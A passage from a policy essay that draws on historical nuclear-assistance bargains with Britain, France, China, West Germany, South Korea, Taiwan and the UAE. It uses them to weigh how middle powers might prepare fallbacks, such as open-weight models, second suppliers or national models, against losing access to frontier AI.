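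The public did not learn that this had changed until 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*. Ullman, who had interviewed more than 100 former officials, dated the assistance from 1973, but the documents Burr collected show that it began earlier. France asked for help with its missiles in December 1969, President Nixon discussed cooperation with President Pompidou in February 1970, and in 1971 Nixon approved what his staff called "minimal aid". The United States would help make existing French missiles more reliable but would not help develop new ones.

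French engineers described their technical problems, and the Americans replied with advice. France said that this saved time and money. It then asked for more, including help with smaller warheads and missiles that could carry several of them. Laws on atomic secrets still restricted what the Americans could tell the French about warheads, so the two sides discussed "negative guidance", in which a French scientist would explain what the team was considering and an American would say if it was the wrong approach.

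It is unclear how much of this guidance France received. Ullman's sources said that France was given guidance, but the available documents show only that France asked for it and that officials disagreed about providing it. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes that a later French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, mentioned the technique in his memoirs. In 1989, the White House told Ullman that the cooperation had always complied with the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*.

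Washington changed course mainly because Nixon, the new president, had different aims. He wanted better relations with France, and he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought a more effective French nuclear force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. France had tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1968, but there is little evidence that this influenced them. The Pentagon's research chief told Kissinger in 1973 that France had the "worst nuclear program in the world".

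France's capability still mattered, because Nixon could hardly have made the same argument for a force that didn't exist. By 1970 France was already a nuclear power, so refusing aid could only leave an ally with less reliable missiles. Officials such as Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, still opposed the aid because it might affect Germany and talks with Moscow. The White House kept the aid secret, probably to avoid similar requests from other allies.

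By 1973 Kissinger also wanted to use the aid to influence European politics. He hoped that rivalry between Britain and France would stop Europe from uniting against the United States. He therefore planned to make the French defence minister "drool" while giving him very little at first. When France and the United States fell out over the Middle East war that October, an American official told the minister that French policies were removing the political basis for the understandings. The newest French requests were dormant by the end of 1974, though work under the earlier agreements continued.

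The interruption did not threaten the French force, which France had built to work without American supplies. When the story broke, the French defence ministry confirmed the technical help but denied any dependence on "foreign technologies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). The ministry had an interest in denying dependence, but the limits on the aid in 1971 support its claim.

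### China gets help first and loses it

The Soviet Union helped China before China had shown that it could build a bomb. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) argues that Nikita Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to support peaceful nuclear research in China because he wanted Mao Zedong's backing in the Soviet leadership struggle. China in turn publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals. Mao intended from the start to use the research as a basis for weapons.

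Moscow was slow to go further. When it offered only basic missile training in 1956, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the missile programme, told his colleagues to keep negotiating but prepare to continue without Soviet aid. In June 1957, Khrushchev defeated his rivals' attempt to remove him. Mao quickly supported him, and within weeks Moscow agreed to discuss military technology.

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union signed an agreement with China to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell it equipment to enrich uranium, and help it develop missiles. Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was returning a favour from Mao. They infer this largely from the sequence of events, which fits their account better than the older view that he acted from revolutionary enthusiasm.

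The Soviet Union gave China extensive help but limited what it shared. A Chinese official recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists working on the programme, while Russian sources put the number at 640. Those lecturing on the bomb had to keep to a 1951 design, and each could discuss only the part he knew. The first missiles China received were a model the Soviet army had already retired. Nie believed that the Soviet Union meant to stay well ahead of China.

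Relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled the island of Jinmen, held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that China could drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China also delayed handing over an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and the missile arrived without a crucial sensor.

Moscow then put off delivering the bomb model. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for it and then rejected the room as insecure. According to a Russian account, the model waited in guarded railway cars for about six months. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter suspending delivery for about two years. The letter gave the test-ban talks with the United States and Britain as the reason, and added that China would not need the data until it could produce its own nuclear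 material.

By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised to support were complete. Another nine had to close for lack of equipment and materials. Chinese leaders cut other parts of the programme and concentrated on the bomb, which they code-named "596" after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal. They tested it on 16 October 1964.

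Shen and Xia think that China could not have done this by 1964 without the earlier Soviet aid. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that foreign aid hindered the program in the long run, because Moscow failed to deliver or was vague about what it would provide. The unfinished projects show how much those broken promises set the program back. But China had gained a research reactor, trained staff and the outline of a complete industry, so the aid probably saved more time than it lost.

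As China got closer to a bomb, Soviet help decreased, and it did not resume after the test. A Soviet diplomat later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow without leverage. China ended up with more autonomy than Britain or France, largely because nobody would help it.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Britain | France | China |
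|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | October 1952 | February 1960 | October 1964 |
| Main help | Research from 1943, weapon designs from 1958 | Missile advice from 1971 | Plants, training and equipment, 1955 to 1960 |
| Supplier's motives | Winning the war, then answering Sputnik | A stronger force against Moscow, influence in Europe | Mao's political support |
| Cost of going without help | Repeating American work during post-war austerity | About a decade of slower missile development | Closed projects and work restarted from the beginning |
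| Autonomy afterwards | Own decision to fire, but American designs and missiles | A force that could work without American supplies | Complete, with no ally's help |

The claim that a supplier shares once its partner can do the work fits Britain in 1958 fairly well, France in 1971 less well, and China not at all. Even in the favourable cases, Britain waited almost six years after its first test and France waited eleven. A government planning such a programme would have to justify the cost without counting on its ally's help.

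Once a country had tested a bomb, a supplier could no longer hope to prevent or delay a new nuclear power by withholding help. It could only make an existing force weaker or more expensive. That removed one reason to refuse, but others remained, such as Fuchs's espionage and American fears about Germany. The United States overrode them only after a shock like Sputnik or under a president like Nixon.

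### Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tests more generally why states help others develop nuclear weapons, using a dataset of "sensitive" transfers to states that did not yet have them. He finds that the supplier's strategic position matters most. He starts from the premise that a new nuclear power limits the freedom of states that could otherwise use conventional force against it, so the strongest states have the most to lose.

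Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* sets out three conditions that follow from this. A state is less likely to help a recipient much weaker than itself. It is more likely to help one that shares an enemy with it, because the new weapons will burden that enemy too. Superpowers feel threatened by the spread of nuclear weapons anywhere and press other states not to help, so a supplier that can resist this pressure is more likely to help.

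French help for Israel from the late 1950s fits Kroenig's theory easily, because France had little ability to use force against Israel and both countries opposed Nasser's Egypt. Soviet help for China is harder to explain. The Soviet Union was far stronger than China and shared a long border with it, which should have discouraged aid, but both saw the United States as an enemy. The theory doesn't predict which consideration should matter more in 1957 or why that should change by 1959. Khrushchev's domestic troubles better explain why the weapons aid began, while his fear that China would pull him into a war is close to Kroenig's reasoning.

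The American agreements with Britain in 1958 and France in 1971 fall outside the theory's main test, because both countries already had the bomb, but the same logic helps to explain them. The United States had already lost whatever freedom of action a nuclear-armed ally would take from it, so it had less to lose from improving that ally's weapons than from helping it get the first one. This also suggests why the United States was most reluctant to help while its allies were still building their first weapons.

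Kroenig's companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, finds that sensitive nuclear transfers are an important cause of proliferation. The link between capability and access is therefore harder to interpret, because each can produce the other. China's capability came partly from Soviet help. Britain's came partly from access to the American program, in a sense, since William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design, had worked at Los Alamos. Anyone who only counted how often capable states received help would mistake some capability that resulted from help for a cause of it.

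### The cases that are missing

Britain, France and China all completed their weapons programmes, so looking only at them makes persistence seem a more reliable way to win access than it was. Suppose ten countries begin a programme, and three complete it and later win their ally's help. A study of those three would make building look like a sure route to access, but a government starting out would have had a three in ten chance of success. Several states gave up weapons programmes, and some of them got something from an ally in return. An unfinished programme may therefore have bargaining value too, but it can't be measured from these three cases.

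These three cases also leave out states that built a capability and lost access as a result. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main supplier countries formed a group to tighten their export rules. India's capability eventually helped it win an exception that restored broad access to civilian nuclear trade, but only in 2008 and with strong American support.

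### Applying the pattern to AI

A middle power that builds its own AI model has a harder task than one that built a bomb in 1960, because the bomb still worked a decade later and a model that matches the frontier can fall behind within months. Britain had a similar problem when the hydrogen bomb made the fission bomb it tested in 1952 outdated. A middle power that wants to trade its capability for access must either keep paying to stay close to the frontier or, as Anderson advised, make the trade while its lead lasts.

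Arguing that a refusal no longer prevents anything may not be enough to win access. Critics of the June 2026 directive made this argument about Fable 5. But the United States refused to share atomic weapon designs with Britain for almost nine years after losing its monopoly in 1949. A supplier that fears leaks, or wants to keep an advantage over its allies, can keep refusing after an adversary has caught up.

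The partners in these cases did better when they had something the supplier lacked. Britain had scientists in 1943, uranium in 1947 and bombers whose targets needed coordinating in 1956. A government with a limited AI budget may therefore gain more from a specialised model or testing method that the leading developers want than from a general model slightly worse than theirs.

China's experience is most relevant to a partner that builds with its supplier's chips, cloud services or engineers. The supplier can watch the project's progress and may withdraw just before it succeeds. The partner should train its own staff early and first finish the parts it cannot replace, even if that delays the model's launch.

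## Preparing a fallback for frontier AI

A fallback has a more modest purpose than the weapons programmes of Britain, France and China. It has to keep essential work going if supply stops, which it can do without matching the supplier's best model. It also improves the partner's bargaining position, provided it would work.

A government has four main options, which the table compares roughly.

| Fallback | Cost | Time to prepare | Quality | Remaining exposure |
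|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on local hardware | Under $1 million for one small installation, far more for a country | Weeks to months once the chips arrive | Three to eight months behind, more on small machines | New chips, new releases |
| Second foreign supplier | A second contract and regular testing | Weeks to months | At or near the frontier | The same government, if both are American |
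| National model | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars | Years | Below the frontier | Chips, often capital and cloud services |
| Shared frontier project | About $500 billion | Two years or more | At the frontier, if it succeeds | Chips and coding tools, at least at first |

### Open-weight models on local hardware

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because a downloaded model keeps falling further behind until its owner replaces it.

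Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public with private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though part of that difference may come from hosting companies running degraded versions of the open models. A cautious ministry could plan for a lag of up to eight months.

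Open models are usually further behind in cyber skills, which matter to a ministry that uses AI to find flaws in its own systems. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, after measuring six to ten months for earlier open models.

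How far GLM-5.2 trails the frontier depends on the kind of task. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, it was about four months behind on 70 narrow cyber exercises and about seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

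In July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, which on average got about halfway through a simulated attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in browser software. The best closed models ran arbitrary code in about twenty cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably see a smaller difference. These tests measure the ability to attack, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would help defenders.

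A ministry also needs hardware that can run the model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with 64 or more processors. At tens of thousands of dollars each, eight processors cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a busy service needs several eight-processor machines.

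Smaller models are cheaper to run but less capable. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 below. The usual four-month estimate is based on models running on large hosted systems, so a hospital with one server should expect a bigger drop.

Chinese developers may not keep publishing their best models. Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max private in 2025. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht doubts that China would continue once other countries depended on its models. If it stopped, buyers could turn to American open models for updates. Raschka found that the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. In December 2026, losing Chinese releases would have put buyers about three months further behind. Washington could restrict future American releases as well,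 which would leave buyers with Mistral and a few smaller developers.

### A second foreign supplier

A second supplier can offer a better model with less work. The protection it gives depends on what goes wrong. Leicht distinguishes three risks: a supplier may raise its prices, reduce supply because computing capacity is scarce, or cut a customer off.

Buying from two American developers protects a customer well against price rises. It helps less in a shortage, which could affect both, so Leicht recommends buying from providers with data centres in different countries. Having two American developers may not help at all if Washington orders a cut-off. In every case, the customer should control the software that connects its applications to the model, so that it can change models without rebuilding the applications.

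*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* calls China "the only other game in town" among frontier suppliers. But a customer that uses a Chinese model through servers in China can be cut off by the Chinese government instead of the American one. A downloaded copy avoids that problem. Leicht told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications, with relatively little risk. An American ally could sensibly keep a second American supplier in case the first fails commercially, and a downloaded model in case it loses access for political reasons.

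### National models in South Korea, Japan and France

South Korea runs its national programme as a competition. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, with a budget of about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) and a target of matching 95 per cent of leading models' performance. It planned to eliminate teams in stages, and dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI at the first review in January 2026. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, which the science ministry considered incompatible with an independent model. LG, which stayed in, said its model ranked seventh among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index.

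The programme still depends on American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors, including about 50,000 for government projects. The country makes the memory those processors need but cannot yet replace the processors themselves.

Japan's Noetra is aiming only at robots and industrial machines. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned about ¥1 trillion (more than $6 billion) over five years for a domestic AI developer. Noetra's cluster of Nvidia processors was still planned when Brookings described it, so there were no results to judge. Brookings notes that China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation, and advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where customers care more about security and legal control than about price.

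Mistral relies more on private money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, of which ASML provided €1.3 billion, and announced a French data centre with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. That December it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, a useful model below the frontier, which it had trained on about 3,000 older Nvidia processors. Anthropic had hundreds of times as much computing power that month, though it used much of it to serve customers.

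For a government that only needs a model to run in an emergency, downloading one is much cheaper than funding a national programme. A national programme also provides engineers who can repair and improve a model, better coverage of the national language, and some protection if foreign developers stop publishing their models. South Korea's and Mistral's models can already provide some of these benefits, but they do not come close to replacing the best American models.

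Leicht warns that a government that has paid for a national model may make its agencies use it even when better ones are available, or put off buying access because success always seems a year away. He would give companies that build national models limited support that doesn't come at the expense of imports. He also suggests that European allies could keep Mistral viable as a joint fallback. A foreign buyer can also take over a successful laboratory. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind a cautionary tale.

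### The $500 billion shared project

If even the best fast follower is not good enough, several states could try to build a frontier model together. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
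| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and let the project operate like a private laboratory. The governments would pay most of the early cost with public money and, in return, own a company that might become very valuable.

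The project would need American researchers, chips and coding agents to get started. Leicht budgets for around 150 senior researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars each. They would bring techniques from their former employers, but laboratories increasingly keep such knowledge within small teams. Without American coding agents, the new laboratory would work more slowly than the companies it was trying to catch.

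Chips are harder to secure, because the United States would have reason to block their export to a project meant to end its advantage. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines and other inputs if the United States stops the sale. He hopes that Nvidia, which would lose both a customer and its supplies, would lobby against a ban. But the United States could retaliate by imposing tariffs or limiting intelligence cooperation, and the coalition would have used its best leverage to protect the project instead of to negotiate access.

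Even if all this worked, Leicht expects that deploying a frontier model would take about two years from the project's launch. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, as chips became harder to buy and American laboratories pulled further ahead. He doesn't expect governments to attempt it, and he still prefers negotiating for access.

Leicht also rejects a cheaper version that stays a few months behind. He argues that a slightly older model won't help if the United States withholds decisive capabilities, and that importing is better if it doesn't. guywj replies that this reasoning risks becoming a case for doing nothing. Leicht's argument is strong if a country faces permanent exclusion from systems it needs for its defence, but much weaker for a short interruption, when the choice may be between an older model and none. The June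 2026 shutdown was a short interruption, and many customers managed with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Attracting an existing laboratory

Buying into an established laboratory might avoid some of these costs. After the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in early 2026, some Europeans suggested that the company relocate. Leicht explains in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that it couldn't, because Europe had too little computing power. The EU's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI processors in total, while one Amazon project was bringing about a million chips online for Anthropic. The company also needed American investors.

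Leicht instead proposes that governments attract part of a laboratory's business. They could offer long-term contracts, investment from pension funds, fast permits for data centres, lower taxes, and copyright rules as permissive as America's. As with his proposal to offer cheap electricity, the laboratory would then have more to lose by cutting off its host countries.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that if a company tried to move abroad, the president could use export controls to stop the chips leaving and emergency economic powers to freeze the necessary payments, without asking Congress. Redwood Research expects a substantial backlash even against a gradual move. Leicht therefore wants governments to present their offers as investment in American companies and to let Washington set limits.

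The United States already lets its companies build data centres abroad, so a modest version of hosting an American laboratory looks feasible. But a host that shuts down an American data centre still can't run the American model without the weights and, in practice, the developer's help. Hosting a laboratory therefore gives the supplier a reason to keep its promise, but it is a poor fallback if the supplier breaks that promise, unless the host also has the right to run other models on the chips.

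### What Europe gained from Galileo before it worked

Europe has built a shared alternative to an American system before. In the 1990s its ships, aircraft and armed forces relied on GPS, the satellite navigation system that the US military runs. Until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In March 2002 EU transport ministers approved the development of Galileo, a system under European civilian control.

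In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, America's deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers that Galileo could interfere with NATO operations. Europe planned to broadcast on frequencies that overlapped with a new American military signal, so if American forces jammed Galileo to keep an enemy from using it, they could jam their own signal too.

In June 2004 the two sides settled. Europe agreed to change its signals so that the Americans could jam them without jamming their own. The United States accepted Galileo, and both sides adopted a common civilian signal design so that one receiver could easily use both systems. They also promised not to discriminate against each other's equipment makers and service providers.

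The first Galileo test satellite went into orbit 18 months later, so the project improved Europe's terms before it worked. But it gave Europe no control over GPS, and much of Europe's leverage came from the overlap between Galileo's planned signals and those of GPS. The overlap was a believable problem because Europe had approved the money and could already build and launch satellites. A planned AI model does not interfere with American systems in this way, so announcing one gives Washington less reason to bargain.

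Galileo took far longer to become a fallback. The EU had aimed for 2008 and expected private investors to pay much of the cost. Negotiations with them collapsed in 2007, taxpayers took over the funding, and the first services began in December 2016. Public spending eventually passed €10 billion, up from an early estimate of about €3.4 billion. Leicht's AI project would cost roughly fifty times as much and have less than a third of the time.

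Galileo itself failed for about a week in July 2019. Most users noticed little, because their receivers could also use GPS. Europe was safer with two systems running side by side than it would have been with either alone.

### Choosing a fallback task by task

A ministry can choose its fallback by listing its essential tasks and checking, for each one, whether the fallback can do it well enough, how many days switching would take, and how long the fallback would then remain good enough. Switching must take less time than the ministry can do without the task, and the fallback must remain good enough for as long as the cut-off the ministry wants to survive.

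The table applies this rule to an imagined health ministry facing a US order against all the newest American models. It covers a cut-off as long as the Fable 5 shutdown and one lasting a year.

| Task | Can stop for | Fallback | Time to switch | Lasts | 19-day cut-off | One-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing discharge letters | 7 days | Small open model on hospital servers | 2 days | Years | Covered | Covered |
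| Finding flaws in hospital software | 14 days | Large open model in a national data centre | 5 days | 6 months | Covered | Not covered |
| Scheduling operations | 3 days | Older model from a second American supplier | 10 days | Until Washington restricts it too | Not covered | Not covered |

The ministry does not need a better model for discharge letters. For scheduling, it should first reduce the time it takes to switch suppliers, perhaps by running both suppliers' models all year. If it also fears a wider American ban, it needs a local model or a way to schedule by hand. To find software flaws during a long cut-off, it needs a reliable source of newer models and enough chips to run them. Only finding flaws might justify helping to pay for a national or shared model, and only if downloaded replacements would not be enough.

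### Running a cut-off drill

The switching times in such a table are guesses until someone measures them. The ministry can do this with a cut-off drill, in which it blocks the supplier's service at a few hospitals and makes staff work with the fallback. Someone must be able to restore the service at once if patients are at risk. The first drill can last a day, but a later one should last at least a week, because backlogs and staff fatigue take time to appear.

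The drill should also block other services that the same order might cut off, such as cloud logins, software updates and remote technical support. Engineers time the switch from the moment they cut the connection, not when staff notice the problem, until the fallback is handling a normal day's work. They then give both models the same past cases and compare the errors. Afterwards they test the return to the original service, including whether records made during the drill transfer correctly.

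The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already places similar duties on banks. They must have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and must test their continuity plans at least once a year. A ministry could repeat its drill every year and whenever it replaces a model, and run at least one drill without telling staff in advance.

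Some fallbacks clearly exist only on paper, even before a drill tests them. The ministry may have tried an open model on a website but never downloaded the weights. Its spare chips may still be on order, or another department may use them all day. Staff may need an American cloud account to log in to the supposedly independent system. The plan may cite the model's score on a public benchmark but contain no results from the ministry's own cases. It may also name an engineer who left last year. If the budget covers buying the system but not running it, the fallback will probably be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

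## Deciding what to give up for access

A supplier may offer a dependent partner supply or protection if the partner gives up its fallback, by dropping its own programme or no longer using a rival's technology. The partner can also agree to keep what it receives away from certain uses and customers. These promises require no money up front, so they tempt governments with little else to offer. The longest record of such exchanges comes from American allies that explored nuclear weapons and then stopped.

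### West Germany's repeated promises

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, and its Western occupiers agreed to restore most of its sovereignty. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere. In July 1956 a newspaper reported that the Pentagon wanted to shrink the US Army by a third, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer began to fear that American troops would leave Germany. By December 1957 his government had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in France in June 1958.

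West German leaders then kept their intentions vague. Adenauer told President Kennedy that the 1954 promise bound his country only while circumstances stayed the same. American officials hoped to settle the matter with the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet carrying nuclear missiles and crewed by several NATO countries. Every participating government would have to agree before the fleet fired, so West Germany would have had a share in the weapons but could not have used them alone. But France opposed the plan, Britain disliked it, and the Soviet Union would not sign a nuclear nonproliferation treaty that allowed the fleet. By early 1965 the Johnson administration had quietly given up on it. West Germany later got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which could discuss nuclear strategy but not decide it.

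Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, West Germany would have to give up nuclear weapons altogether. The West German government used its reluctance to get better terms. The European atomic agency, Euratom, would carry out inspections, which eased fears that Soviet inspectors would spy on German industry, and the treaty would run for 25 years instead of indefinitely. Chancellor Willy Brandt signed it in November 1969, and West Germany ratified it in 1975.

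Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that American protection alone might not have been enough to stop allies from seeking nuclear weapons, and that Washington also needed to threaten to withdraw it. Miller (2016) sets out the reasoning in *Article Review 50*. An ally in danger can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it wants both the protection and a bomb of its own. The protector must therefore threaten to leave if the ally keeps pursuing the bomb and promise to stay if it stops. The more the ally depends on the protector's forces, the better the threat works. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American allies explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

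The evidence that a US threat decided West Germany's nuclear policy is mixed. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, the US national security adviser, told a senior West German politician that building a bomb would tear the alliance apart. But the politician seems to have left this out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, whose government had already decided against a national bomb. Kiesinger never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Willy Brandt signed it after an election, when Washington was applying little pressure. He did so largely because he wanted better relations with Eastern Europe.

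Gerzhoy is probably right that dependence on American forces ruled out a German bomb. Kiesinger admitted in 1969 that his country would eventually have to sign. Dependence explains less about when West Germany signed or on what terms, and it got better terms by delaying. It had also received something in return for its restraint more than once, because its first promise was narrow enough to leave it more to offer later.

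### What South Korea and Taiwan got for stopping

South Korea was poorer and more exposed than West Germany. President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions there in 1971 over President Park Chung-hee's objections, and Park started a nuclear weapons programme the next year. He ordered a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and sought a research reactor from Canada.

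American officials discovered the programme in late 1974. They threatened to block finance for South Korea's second nuclear power station, and the US ambassador asked whether South Korea would risk its "vital partnership" with the United States. They also pressed France and Canada not to supply the equipment. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976. President Ford made no further troop cuts and offered advanced weapons.

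Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. In 1976 its government promised again not to build a bomb, and US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told his ambassador not to express satisfaction. Inspectors later found unmonitored openings in Taiwan's research reactor. The United States demanded that Taiwan hand over its plutonium and end all work that could lead to weapons material, then found a secret uranium enrichment project in 1978. Taiwan resumed the programme in the 1980s. In 1988 an official in the programme who had been informing the CIA defected, and the United States forced Taiwan to close the reactor.

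| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington threatened | Loss of reactor finance and technology, and damage to the alliance | Loss of civil nuclear cooperation |
| What the ally gave up | The French plant and the weapons programme | Reprocessing, enrichment, plutonium and finally the reactor |
| What it received | Reactor finance, weapons, a pause in troop cuts | Continued civil nuclear supply and arms sales |
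| What followed | In 1977 President Carter announced the withdrawal of US ground troops | In December 1978 Carter announced the end of the defence treaty |

Neither ally secured lasting protection. Carter suspended the withdrawal of US troops from South Korea in 1979, but by then South Korea had spent two years preparing for it. Taiwan lost its defence treaty because Washington wanted diplomatic relations with Beijing, and more nuclear restraint would not have changed that. An AI supplier could likewise honour every term of an access deal until a more important interest led it to withdraw.

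Both allies also kept some capability in reserve. South Korean scientists carried out secret plutonium research in the early 1980s. That may have been a sensible precaution against abandonment, but it gave the United States a reason to distrust South Korea's later promises.

### When latency gives leverage

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having built one. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe studies how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used it against superpowers. He explains in a summary for the NPS Foundation that leverage rises and then falls as a country gets closer to a bomb, because a country with too little capability can't make a believable threat to build one, and a country with too much can't make a believable promise to stop.

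A supplier rewards restraint only if it expects the partner to continue its program without a deal and stop with one. According to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, a nuclear program is useful for this kind of bargaining around the point where it can produce fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at the core of a weapon.

By 1977, Japan had built a reprocessing plant at Tokai, and it had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before. The plant would handle fuel enriched in the United States, so Japan needed American consent to run it. President Carter opposed reprocessing, but that September he agreed to a two-year trial, and Japan postponed other plans for using plutonium. Japan's plant was ready to operate, and its treaty commitments made its promise of peaceful use easy to accept. But Japan's nuclear latency may not fully explain the agreement.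 The Soviet Union was building up its forces in the region, which gave Carter good reason not to quarrel with Japan.

South Korea failed because its capability was too small. It had a contract for a reprocessing plant but had not built it, and Washington could stop the project by pressing the companies and governments supplying it. An ally in that position has little to bargain with, because the stronger state can impose restraint more easily than it can secure it by offering concessions. Park won a pause in U.S. troop cuts, but he could not make it last.

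Miller asks why allies start such programmes if they can expect American pressure. Some may hope to keep them secret, and others may want a bargaining chip. He argues that West Germany misjudged the American reaction because the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint until the 1970s. The United States has that reputation now, so a partner today should be able to anticipate the reaction.

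### Civil reactors in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned these private bargains into a general one. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

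The exchange was uneven because an inspector can check whether a country has diverted uranium, but the treaty sets no quantity or date for the technology the country should receive. No supplier has to sell to a particular customer, and countries that want American reactors or fuel must still negotiate a separate agreement with the US government.

The United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, although it had no plants for either and no urgent need for them. That December it ordered four reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion. The design contained American technology, so the agreement mattered even though the supplier was Korean. All four reactors were operating by 2024 and could supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

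Emirati negotiators also protected themselves in case they had conceded too much. If the United States gives better terms to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, the Emirates can ask for talks on amending the agreement to match. The provision guarantees only talks, and it doesn't cover concessions to states outside the region.

Those limits began to matter in November 2025, when the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. For decades, South Korea had accepted tight American control over both. The statement came with a wider settlement in which South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. Because South Korea is not in the Middle East, the Emirates gained no right to reopen their own agreement.

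Saudi Arabia had long refused to give up enrichment, and it might not have to. That same month, it and the United States declared that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement. A report that the administration later sent to Congress listed enrichment among the areas of possible cooperation. If a final agreement allows enrichment, the Emirates could ask for the same.

Waiting may have earned Saudi Arabia better terms, but the Emirates had four working reactors before Saudi Arabia had any. The Emirates made a good trade by giving up an enrichment plant they were unlikely to build. Their deal also shows that a country can trade restraint for access without making a threat, when the supplier values the example that restraint sets for others.

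### How the Emirates gave up Chinese hardware

The Emirates made a similar choice over AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs G42, its leading AI company. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that advanced chips or know-how might reach China through it. In December 2023 its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work closely with both the United States and China. By February 2024 it had also sold its investments in China.

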